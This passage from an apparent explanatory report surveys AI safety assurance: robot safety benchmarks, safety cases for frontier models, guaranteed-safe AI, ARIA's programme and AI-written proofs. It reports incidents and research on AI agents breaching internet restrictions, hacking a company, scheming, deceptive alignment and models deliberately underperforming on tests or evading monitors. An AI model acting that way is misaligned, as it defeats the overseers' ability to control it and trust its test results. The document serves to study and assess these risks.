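*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) found a similar gap in simulated robot arms. It kept the tasks from two existing benchmarks and added safety rules, such as not pressing on furniture with more than 200 newtons, moving a nearby object by more than 5 mm, or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen models succeeded in over 90% of tabletop tasks but broke at least one rule in 18–28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke a rule.

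These percentages do not measure danger to people, because the scenes contained no people and a violation could be as minor as moving a salt shaker by 6 mm. They do show that a task score can't replace a safety score. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded far more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but also broke the rules more often. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), by contrast, the more capable models tended to be safer, although all of them were sometimes unsafe. Better models may therefore reduce the problem, but an integrator would have to measure safety separately to know.

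### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that engineers stop trying to make the model itself trustworthy enough to control a machine. Their Foundation Model Assurance Stack combines methods for system design, testing and verification with protection at runtime. For a car approaching a pedestrian, it might work like this:

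1. The model turns the camera images into a symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects and relations, such as "pedestrian, 22 m ahead, in our lane".
2. An interface defines what each entry means, including its units, its time, its uncertainty and what to report if the model can't tell.
3. Planning software applies explicit rules to the list. Engineers can verify these rules because they refer to pedestrians and distances instead of pixels.
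4. A Simplex monitor checks the result and switches to a verified controller if necessary.

Contracts connect the parts by stating what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Suppose the perception component guarantees distances to within 1 m in daylight, and the planner assumes an error of at most 2 m. If a supplier's update increases the perception error to 1.5 m, the planner's assumption still holds and its proof remains valid. If the error grows to 2.5 m, engineers have to redo the proof or reject the update. Either way, they would not need to reassess the whole car.

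Engineers can also use foundation models as tools, provided that something else checks the models' work. Zheng and colleagues cite TARGET, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a structured language. Conventional software then checks the translation and builds test scenarios from it. Another tool, SAFE, does much the same with accident reports. This kind of check can reject a malformed or inconsistent rule, but it may take a person to notice that a well-formed rule misses an exception in the law.

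The stack is a research agenda, with no results for a complete system. The agenda includes the caveat that if the model leaves a pedestrian off the list, the planner's reasoning may be correct but based on an inaccurate description of the scene. Contracts also don't remove the need for testing. If the perception contract allowed one missed pedestrian in 100,000, the rule of three would require about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss, and engineers would need new evidence after every update.

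### The case for end-to-end models

Elluswamy said Tesla used to build its software in separate modules, which were easier to debug, but found the interface between perception and planning "ill-defined" and "lossy". Elluswamy gave the example of a car that steers around a large puddle by crossing into the empty oncoming lane. Programmers would find it hard to write down how bad a puddle is compared with the risk of using that lane, or to list in advance everything about the scene that matters. A network can learn such judgements from human drivers.

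The argument about lost information has a mathematical form. Let X be everything the sensors record and g(X) the summary that an interface passes on. A planner that receives X can always calculate g(X) and ignore the rest, so the lowest expected cost it can achieve is no higher than for a planner that receives only the summary:

min E[cost using X] ≤ min E[cost using g(X)]

This comparison is between the best possible planners, but a trained network may be far from the best. In the *ReactBench-AD* experiment, an ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, while the driving models planned to drive through most of them. A simple rule to brake for any detected object in the car's path might have done better. However, the test favours the detector, because people and cars are among the objects it was built to find.

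*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that end-to-end systems have fewer components but are hard to interpret. Elluswamy replies that the same network can also output the objects it detects and explain its decisions in words. These outputs may help engineers find faults, but the car's driving does not have to depend on them, and the Alpamayo models' explanations often didn't match their plans.

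Waymo disagrees with Tesla's approach. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Both companies are defending their own products. Waymo's record on city streets is the strongest evidence for any driverless design, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps. Tesla doesn't publish the data needed to calculate a comparable record.

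Waymo's design suggests that an interface can be both rich and checkable. Its components exchange learned representations, which preserve more information than a list of objects, and developers can train the components together. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which help a separate layer check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. But that layer also uses AI, so it is not the simple, verified monitor that Simplex calls for.

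*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) tests a stricter separation. A large model interprets images and instructions, then passes a few numbers between −1 and 1 to a small network. The small network also receives distance measurements and selects the robot's action. Verification tools can't handle the large model, but they can handle the small network, which has only two layers of 32 units. Corsi and colleagues looked for regions in which the small network acts safely for every allowed value of those numbers, so the result doesn't depend on what the large model outputs. Outside these regions, a runtime shield replaces unsafe actions.

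In three simulated settings, the shielded system never broke a safety rule. The shield rarely replaced an action, and it reduced performance only slightly. Corsi and colleagues also transferred one of the learned policies to a physical robot without retraining.

A distance sensor can't detect every kind of harm. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates the question of whether an action is physically safe from whether it suits the situation and what people intend. A robot could hand a knife to a small child without hitting anything or exceeding a force limit. Preventing that requires understanding the scene, which is why developers wanted a foundation model. The evidence so far supports an independent check for hazards that engineers can measure. It is much weaker on whether the main driving system should also have to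 work through a hand-designed list of objects.

### The laboratory and the integrator

The laboratory that develops a foundation model does alignment work, training it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and report its reasoning honestly. The integrator then has to show that the same model is safe as part of a car or robot. Problems such as actions that don't match the model's stated reasoning now matter to both the laboratory and the integrator. However, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* finds that research on these models is split between robotics, security, alignment and autonomous-systems safety, and that these fields share little with each other.

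The car industry has a procedure for parts whose supplier does not know which vehicle they will go into. Under ISO 26262, the supplier can develop such a part as a "safety element out of context" by writing down the requirements and conditions it has assumed. The carmaker then checks that these assumptions hold for the vehicle. An AI laboratory could do something similar for a driving model. This would be much harder for a general-purpose model, because the assumptions would have to cover uses the laboratory has never considered.

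The integrator's changes can also undo the laboratory's safety training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning aligned language models, even on harmless data, could make them more willing to comply with harmful requests. A carmaker that retrains a model to brake harder would need to check that it still rejects dangerous instructions, because the laboratory tested the model before it was retrained.

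## Do safety cases carry over to the most capable AI models?

A carmaker that builds a foundation model into its product has to argue that the car is safe. Since 2024, researchers have proposed that laboratories also make safety cases for their frontier models themselves. A laboratory would have to show that a model with no fixed use will not cause a catastrophe, whereas SMIRK's developers had to show that a car would brake for people on an empty country road in daylight.

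### How AI laboratories took up the idea

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI, pointing out that six British industries already used them. They sorted the arguments a developer could make into four types:

- Inability: the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe where the developer plans to use it.
- Control: outside safeguards would stop the model even if it tried.
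- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but will not.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

Inability is the simplest of these arguments to make, but it no longer holds once models are capable enough, and developers then need one of the others. Clymer and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths.

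Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so. The paper doesn't cover companies that build products on another company's model, so a carmaker that does this would still need its own safety case.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since helped write templates for arguing, for example, that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks or that safeguards prevent people from misusing it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies.

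OpenAI published its own guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), after misaligned AI agents had caused a series of security incidents. The company says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

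*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. The documentation covers the model's training, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring of its actions. Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI plans to pause every run that depends on that case.

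OpenAI's September guidelines did not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also link to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the September guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

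### An inability argument, step by step

In November 2024, Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model might help cause harm, derives test tasks from each, decides how to run the tests, and reports the results. If one of the listed dangers is that an unskilled criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the argument needs four inferences, each of which can fail.

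| Inference | In the hospital example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is acceptable if the model can't help with any listed attack | Break-ins by unskilled criminals are on the list | The list leaves out another kind of attack |
| The model can't help with the attack if it can't do the test tasks | Find a weak server, get in, take over the network | Someone else supplies the step the model can't do |
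| The model can't do the tasks if it fails them under test conditions | Testers give it standard hacking tools and two hours per network | Criminals have better tools or more time |
| The model fails the tasks if testers see no successes | It breaks into none of 30 practice networks | There were too few attempts, or the model held back |

The first inference has the same weakness as any hazard list, and someone also has to decide which risks are acceptable for the argument to work. The second depends on what testers ask the model to do. A model that fails at one step when asked to carry out a whole attack alone may still be very useful to a criminal who can buy that step from somebody else. Testers therefore need some trials in which people work with the model, and these are slow and expensive.

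The third inference gets weaker after release, because customers keep finding better ways to use a model. If the developer publishes the weights, customers can also retrain the model. A developer can allow for this by giving its testers better tools than a criminal is likely to have, but it has to guess how much better.

The fourth is partly statistical. By the rule of three, no successes in 30 attempts rules out only success rates above about 10%. At a 10% success rate, a criminal who tried 20 hospitals would have an 88% chance of getting into at least one. More tests without a success would lower that figure, unless the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly in them.

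In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument backed by test results. Mary Phuong and colleagues considered scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need to be able to get around oversight and to reason about its own situation. They built five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second, and found no concerning level of either in the leading models of the time. They concluded that a model that failed these tests was almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming. This again relies on the second inference, here that the tests are easier than real scheming.

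An inability argument also no longer holds once a model gains the ability in question. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template when a developer could plausibly claim that its model was poor at hacking. A leading laboratory could hardly claim that after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that can't claim inability has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

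Clymer and other colleagues published an example of such an argument in 2025. In it, a developer pays experts to get around the safeguards, measures how much effort they need, and uses the result to model how many would-be attackers would give up. The last step requires data on how many people attempt such attacks and what deters them, but very little exists.

### What safety engineers object to

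Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York reviewed this literature in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They accept that the test methods are rigorous. Their main objection is that developers build a model first and then argue that it is safe because they have not found it doing anything dangerous. Aircraft manufacturers test how a propeller withstands a bird strike, but the safety case for an aircraft also depends on the decisions its engineers made while designing it. A safety case that starts at deployment mostly leaves out the equivalent decisions for a frontier model, such as what to remove from the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read.

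Feakins and colleagues also consider the hazard analysis inconsistent. A badly specified goal is a well-known hazard, but under Clymer's definition, it is unclear whether such a goal counts as a hazard before it can cause billions of dollars of damage. A model that flatters its users might harm them psychologically and still fall below this threshold. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold high to keep the problem manageable. Aviation engineers instead list the failure conditions before rating their severity, so the minor ones stay on record.

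Their third complaint is that arguments are missing. One claim in the cyberattack template is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, and the diagram attaches evidence directly to this claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. In the hospital example, this would mean going straight from "no break-ins in 30 practice networks" to "no risk", without the second and third inferences, where most of the doubt is.

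These omissions weaken the original reason for using safety cases. Clymer's group and Buhl's both justify the method by its use in other industries, but that record provides little evidence about a version without the hazard analysis and the design decisions. None of the frontier safety-case work that Feakins and colleagues surveyed had been formally peer reviewed, either. OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism by requiring a safety case before and during training.

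### The York case study

Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments that was used for about three-quarters of British military aircraft in 2014. The top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, the argument addresses two hazardous events. In the first, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the second, deceptive alignment, the model behaves well in training and tests while pursuing other goals. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

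They also show how a developer would deal with the risk that remains. A model learns about dangerous weapons from training data that is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains it on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, though this can also make it more inclined to flatter. Some harmful requests still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and record why.

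This makes the safety case better organized, because a reviewer can see which control deals with which hazard, but it does less to strengthen the evidence. The case study covers two hazardous events out of many, and much of its support comes from published research on methods such as filtering training data, not from tests of a particular system. Such research can show that a method reduces a risk without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

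Feakins and colleagues cite experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the remaining rate were 0.5% and held in real use, a model would scheme in 5,000 of every million tasks. The real rate is probably lower, since the researchers designed the tests to provoke scheming, but nobody knows by how much.

### From a measurement to a useful claim

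Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the useful claim an engineer wants to make. In aviation, the measured claim might be that a strict form of coverage testing found no errors, and the useful claim that the program contains no unreachable code. An accepted theory of coverage testing connects the two. For frontier models, Bloomfield and Rushby find no theory that would turn "testers failed to make the model misbehave" into a claim about its behaviour in general, and better diagrams would not supply one. A developer can write the argument that Feakins and colleagues found missing, but without such a theory reviewers would have little reason to believe it.

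They therefore think the usual methods, such as random testing and red-teaming, give very low confidence. More effort with the same methods wouldn't be enough for a critical system, which may need a failure rate thousands or millions of times lower than an everyday system's. They also criticise companies for dealing with a model's faults mainly by adjusting the model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would add independent guards and backups around the model, as in a Simplex architecture.

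A guard needs something definite to check, which is easiest to find in a particular application. Bloomfield and Rushby want laboratories to work through a few representative applications in detail with the people who develop them. The laboratories would then have real environments in which to look for hazards, but they would learn less about uses that nobody has chosen to study.

### Does writing a safety case distort the reasoning?

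Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who developed AI control, argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report collects the evidence for and against a company's models being dangerous. A safety case is meant to show that the risk is acceptable, and Greenblatt thinks that arguing for a set conclusion makes people reason worse. A company that can't honestly show that its risk is low may be tempted to exaggerate how strong its argument is.

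Safety engineers have long worried about safety cases that exist only to satisfy a requirement, which they call "paper safety". Tim Kelly, who developed Goal Structuring Notation, was writing about "shelf-ware" in 2008. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died.

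Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before the crash, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", which is quite close to Greenblatt's proposal, but the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea.

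Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, and that a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development, as Greenblatt wants companies to do. That is a fair account of the method's aims, but the Nimrod's safety case was done badly even though it came from an experienced contractor in an industry that knew the method well. A laboratory that is new to safety cases and in a hurry to release a model seems at least as likely to produce paper safety.

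Other replies change the procedure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. OpenAI's dissent report is a version of this, although its author works for the same company as the people it criticises. If a process sometimes stops a project, that is also evidence that it is more than paperwork. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI based that decision on test results, so it is better evidence that the tests are useful than that safety cases are.

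Paper safety may also get easier to produce. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that safety cases were once evidence that the people who wrote them understood the system, but that this may no longer hold when people work under time pressure and AI writes the documents. They propose that whoever approves a system should also have to show that they can explain the safety case, use it to reason and make predictions, challenge it and revise it.

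Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Starting from Google DeepMind's scheming argument, they found timing problems. The company may detect scheming too late to respond, the model may become more capable during the period the claim is meant to cover, and switching the agent off does not remove its code from robots already sold. They add that frontier developers' customers could use a safety case for the model as part of their own, but developers do not currently provide one. They have not yet tested their questions on real decision-makers.

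### Risks with no precedent

A more basic doubt is whether any argument can put a limit on a risk that nobody has observed. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculated risk has to include the chance that the calculation is wrong:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million per year. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total risk is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. This is 11 times the safety case's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Improving the tests to lower the one-in-a-million estimate to one in a billion would hardly change the total.

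By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no other information would need 98 earlier safety cases that had all proved correct to be 99% confident in the next one. Frontier AI has nothing like that record. The same formula applies to aircraft, but there the accident record shows roughly how often such safety arguments turn out wrong.

Safety engineers have two replies. The first is that risk assessment doesn't always need an exact probability. Feakins and colleagues note that if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it is an infinite risk. They turn to a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any reduction, so no cost would be disproportionate and the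 company could never stop.

The principle works only if someone gives the harm a finite value and estimates how much each safeguard reduces its probability. British practice also sets a limit above which a risk is normally intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. The suggested limit for a member of the public is a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year. A laboratory could adopt that limit for the risk of human extinction, but it has no accepted way to show that the risk is below it.

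The second reply is to look for arguments that don't depend on statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This is also an inability argument, but it is far stronger than a list of failed tests because it follows from physics. The nearest equivalent in AI may be that a model with no internet connection can't attack a computer elsewhere, though this depends on the connection really being absent. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

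Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest judging how critical each decision is by how much harm a wrong one could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover. A laboratory that releases a model to a few customers can withdraw it, so the safety case for that step can be weaker than the one for publishing the weights, which nobody can take back. This makes the problem more manageable for most harms, but it doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic.

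### Which parts transfer

A laboratory can adopt the organisational parts of the method without any scientific advance, by keeping a log of hazards, writing down its assumptions and naming the person who accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's rule that a new security hole can stop a training run resembles the continuous assurance that Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed for robots. AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, would be harder to apply because it starts from system safety requirements, which a general-purpose model does not have.

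The evidence is the larger gap. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not make it attempt subversion.
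3. It has not attempted subversion while staff were using it.
4. If it reasoned about subversion, monitors would detect this.

Apollo can look for evidence on the first claim in the training records, although there is a great deal to read. The second relies on tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The third depends on the fourth, since a log with no recorded attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them. Even if all four claims are true of the model inside OpenAI, it may behave differently with customers or after more training. A safety engineer would ask for a fifth claim to cover that, and at present it is hard to see what evidence could support it.

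Outside review is also much weaker than in aviation, where a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until the regulator certifies it. Under the September guidelines, everyone who can veto a training run works for OpenAI. Apollo, one of four outside assessors, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce, another assessor, will see some of OpenAI's safety-case documentation. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

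## Can AI systems be given mathematical safety guarantees?

Apollo's assessors, like anyone who tests a frontier model, can observe only a sample of its behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that highly capable or safety-critical AI needs stronger evidence, such as a mathematical bound on the probability of harm. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of the theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

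Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A world model lets the specification cover outcomes, such as whether two aircraft collide, as well as the AI's outputs. Closed-loop verification already does this for small machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to far more complex systems.

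"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades different ways of building the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is a weak world model, a causal model that experts have fully audited is better, and a model that provably follows from the laws of physics is better still. The paper rates verifiers from 0 to 10, with automated red-teaming at level 4 or 5. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

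### Balancing an electricity grid

Grid operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists this task among the possible early demonstrations. Suppose an AI controller decides every five minutes how much each power station and battery should produce, and how much to hold in reserve.

The world model would start with the grid's frequency, which is 50 Hz in Britain. If supply suddenly falls short, the spinning turbines slow down and the frequency drops:

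fall in Hz per second = 50 × shortfall / (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

If a 50 Hz grid has 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing a 1 GW power station makes its frequency fall by 0.125 Hz per second. If batteries replace the lost power after two seconds, the fall stops at 49.75 Hz. The model also needs the capacity of each transmission line, the failure rates of power stations, and forecasts of demand and wind. Human behaviour is harder to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

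The specification might limit the probability that the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, at which Britain's grid automatically starts to disconnect customers. It would also have to limit deliberate disconnections, because a controller could otherwise keep the frequency steady by cutting off a town whenever supply ran short. Somebody has to choose the acceptable probability and decide whether disconnecting a hospital counts as worse than disconnecting a warehouse.

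The verifier then has to show that the controller keeps enough reserve in every state and for every failure the model allows. In *Safeguarded AI*, a later version of Dalrymple's plan, Ammann warns that a direct proof for a neural network controlling a grid may be infeasible. The alternative is a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. One kind, a Lyapunov function, gives each state a number that always falls as the system moves towards its target, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. An AI system could search for the function, and a small trusted program could check it.

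A British blackout in August 2019 shows what such a proof could leave out. After a lightning strike, a wind farm and a gas power station both lost output, and many small generators switched themselves off. The losses totaled about 1.9 GW, nearly twice the reserve, and more than a million customers lost power. In the simplified model above, with 1 GW of reserve, losing that much at once would lower the frequency to 48.8 Hz in about eight seconds. A proof that the grid could survive any single loss of up to 1 GW would still have been correct, but it would not have covered this combined loss. The danger came from failures with a shared cause, as when two pedestrian detectors miss the same person.

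### The dispute over world models

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million for each five-minute step on the grid. A year has 105,120 steps, so even a perfect proof guarantees safety for the year with a probability of only about 90%.

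They suggest proving safety for a limited period and then renewing the proof. The same formula gives 99.97% for a single day, but over 365 days the figure still falls to 90%, so renewal helps only if engineers find and correct errors in the model along the way. Someone also has to justify the value of ε. By the rule of three, showing from records alone that ε is below one in a million would take three million steps without a discrepancy, or about 28 years.

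One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is to make the model conservative, so that it allows for more than will really happen. This works if the extra possibilities are not too extreme. If the model let all of Britain's roughly 28 million households switch on a 3-kilowatt kettle at once, demand would jump by 84 GW, more than the whole country normally uses. No controller could meet the specification, so engineers would have to use evidence about how people behave to rule out some possibilities.

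Another reply is to check the model's assumptions during operation and switch to a trusted backup if they fail, as in a Simplex architecture. On a power grid, this should work well for gradual changes, such as new rooftop solar panels that make demand forecasts less accurate. It would help less with a lightning strike, where the assumption fails only seconds before the harm and enough reserve power has to be ready beforehand.

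Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is less convincing than their other replies, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try.

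It is harder to dismiss their more general point that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that a regulator can challenge them.

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong that detailed guarantees about the physical world would also need data on its starting conditions that nobody can collect. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing for the uncertainty, so the guarantee again relies partly on measurement.

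### Specifying harm

Dalrymple's original plan for a safety specification compares what happens with the AI to what would have happened without it:

P(someone is injured, but would not have been if the AI had done nothing) ≤ p

Comparing an AI system's actions with doing nothing avoids blaming it for accidents it did not cause. But if a power grid controller did nothing, supply would soon stop matching demand and cause blackouts, so almost any controller would look safe by comparison. It would be better to compare the controller with the present operators, but engineers would then have to model the operators' decisions too.

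"Injured" is also easier to define than "harmed". To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a model of what each user might do with the advice and what would happen as a result. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that simpler measures of harm are subject to Goodhart's law.

They reply that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system when they can't do so for its parts. For example, "The car does not hit anyone" is clearer than any rule about which pixels show a pedestrian. However, proving that claim requires a model of how often the detector misses people, and engineers can get that rate only by testing. Another suggestion is to have AI systems criticise draft specifications and find cases where two drafts conflict. This could expose ambiguities, although people would still have to choose between the drafts.

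Some useful specifications are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These would be valuable even without a general definition of harm. Their guarantees would still depend on the hardware, since attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

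### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, backed these ideas with a £59 million programme. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the original plan in February 2024. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would model an application, help people specify what counts as safe, and let another AI system act only within limits supported by a checked proof. If verification of the main controller failed, a backup with stronger guarantees would take over.

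Dalrymple hoped to change what governments and companies thought was possible. In a simplified game-theory model, they would have reason to confine superhuman AI to such systems if the research took less than 15 years and the systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. Dalrymple planned to persuade them with a successful demonstration on a power grid or a supply chain.

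The plan had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine British teams working on applications. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning, but cancelled that strand after paying for initial proposals.

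ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, and it decided that building better tools for those models to use would achieve more than training its own specialised models. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason for changing the applications. The agency had hoped to show companies a safer way to deploy powerful AI than through a general chat service, but that depended on the riskiest models not becoming openly available. Once they are, a gatekeeper protects only the organisations that choose to use one.

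ARIA therefore dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who had taken over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. According to the plan, the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Energy grids remain a possible later application.

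Software is a sensible place to start, because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a country's electricity demand. There was also a precedent in an earlier DARPA programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Under the current funding call, teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate red team attacks each system they verify. Work on the physical applications is still preparatory. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, but ARIA's account of its work includes no proven bound on risk. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

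### The falling cost of proof

The change of plan relies on AI greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs. The standard comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

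In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

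Anthropic's model Claude turned each existing fuzz test into a formal specification, then wrote a proof that the compiled program met it. Rocq, a conventional program, checked every step of the proof. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. When it found one, it corrected the code and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report.

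That report and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describe the limits of the proofs:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| Crashes caused by memory errors | Wrong results |
| 239 test programs that call the libraries | Other ways of calling them |
| Every input up to 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Code compiled for RISC-V processors | The same library compiled for other processors |
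| Programs that run as a single thread | Programs that do several things at once |
| A modelled Linux environment | Faults in the real operating system or hardware |

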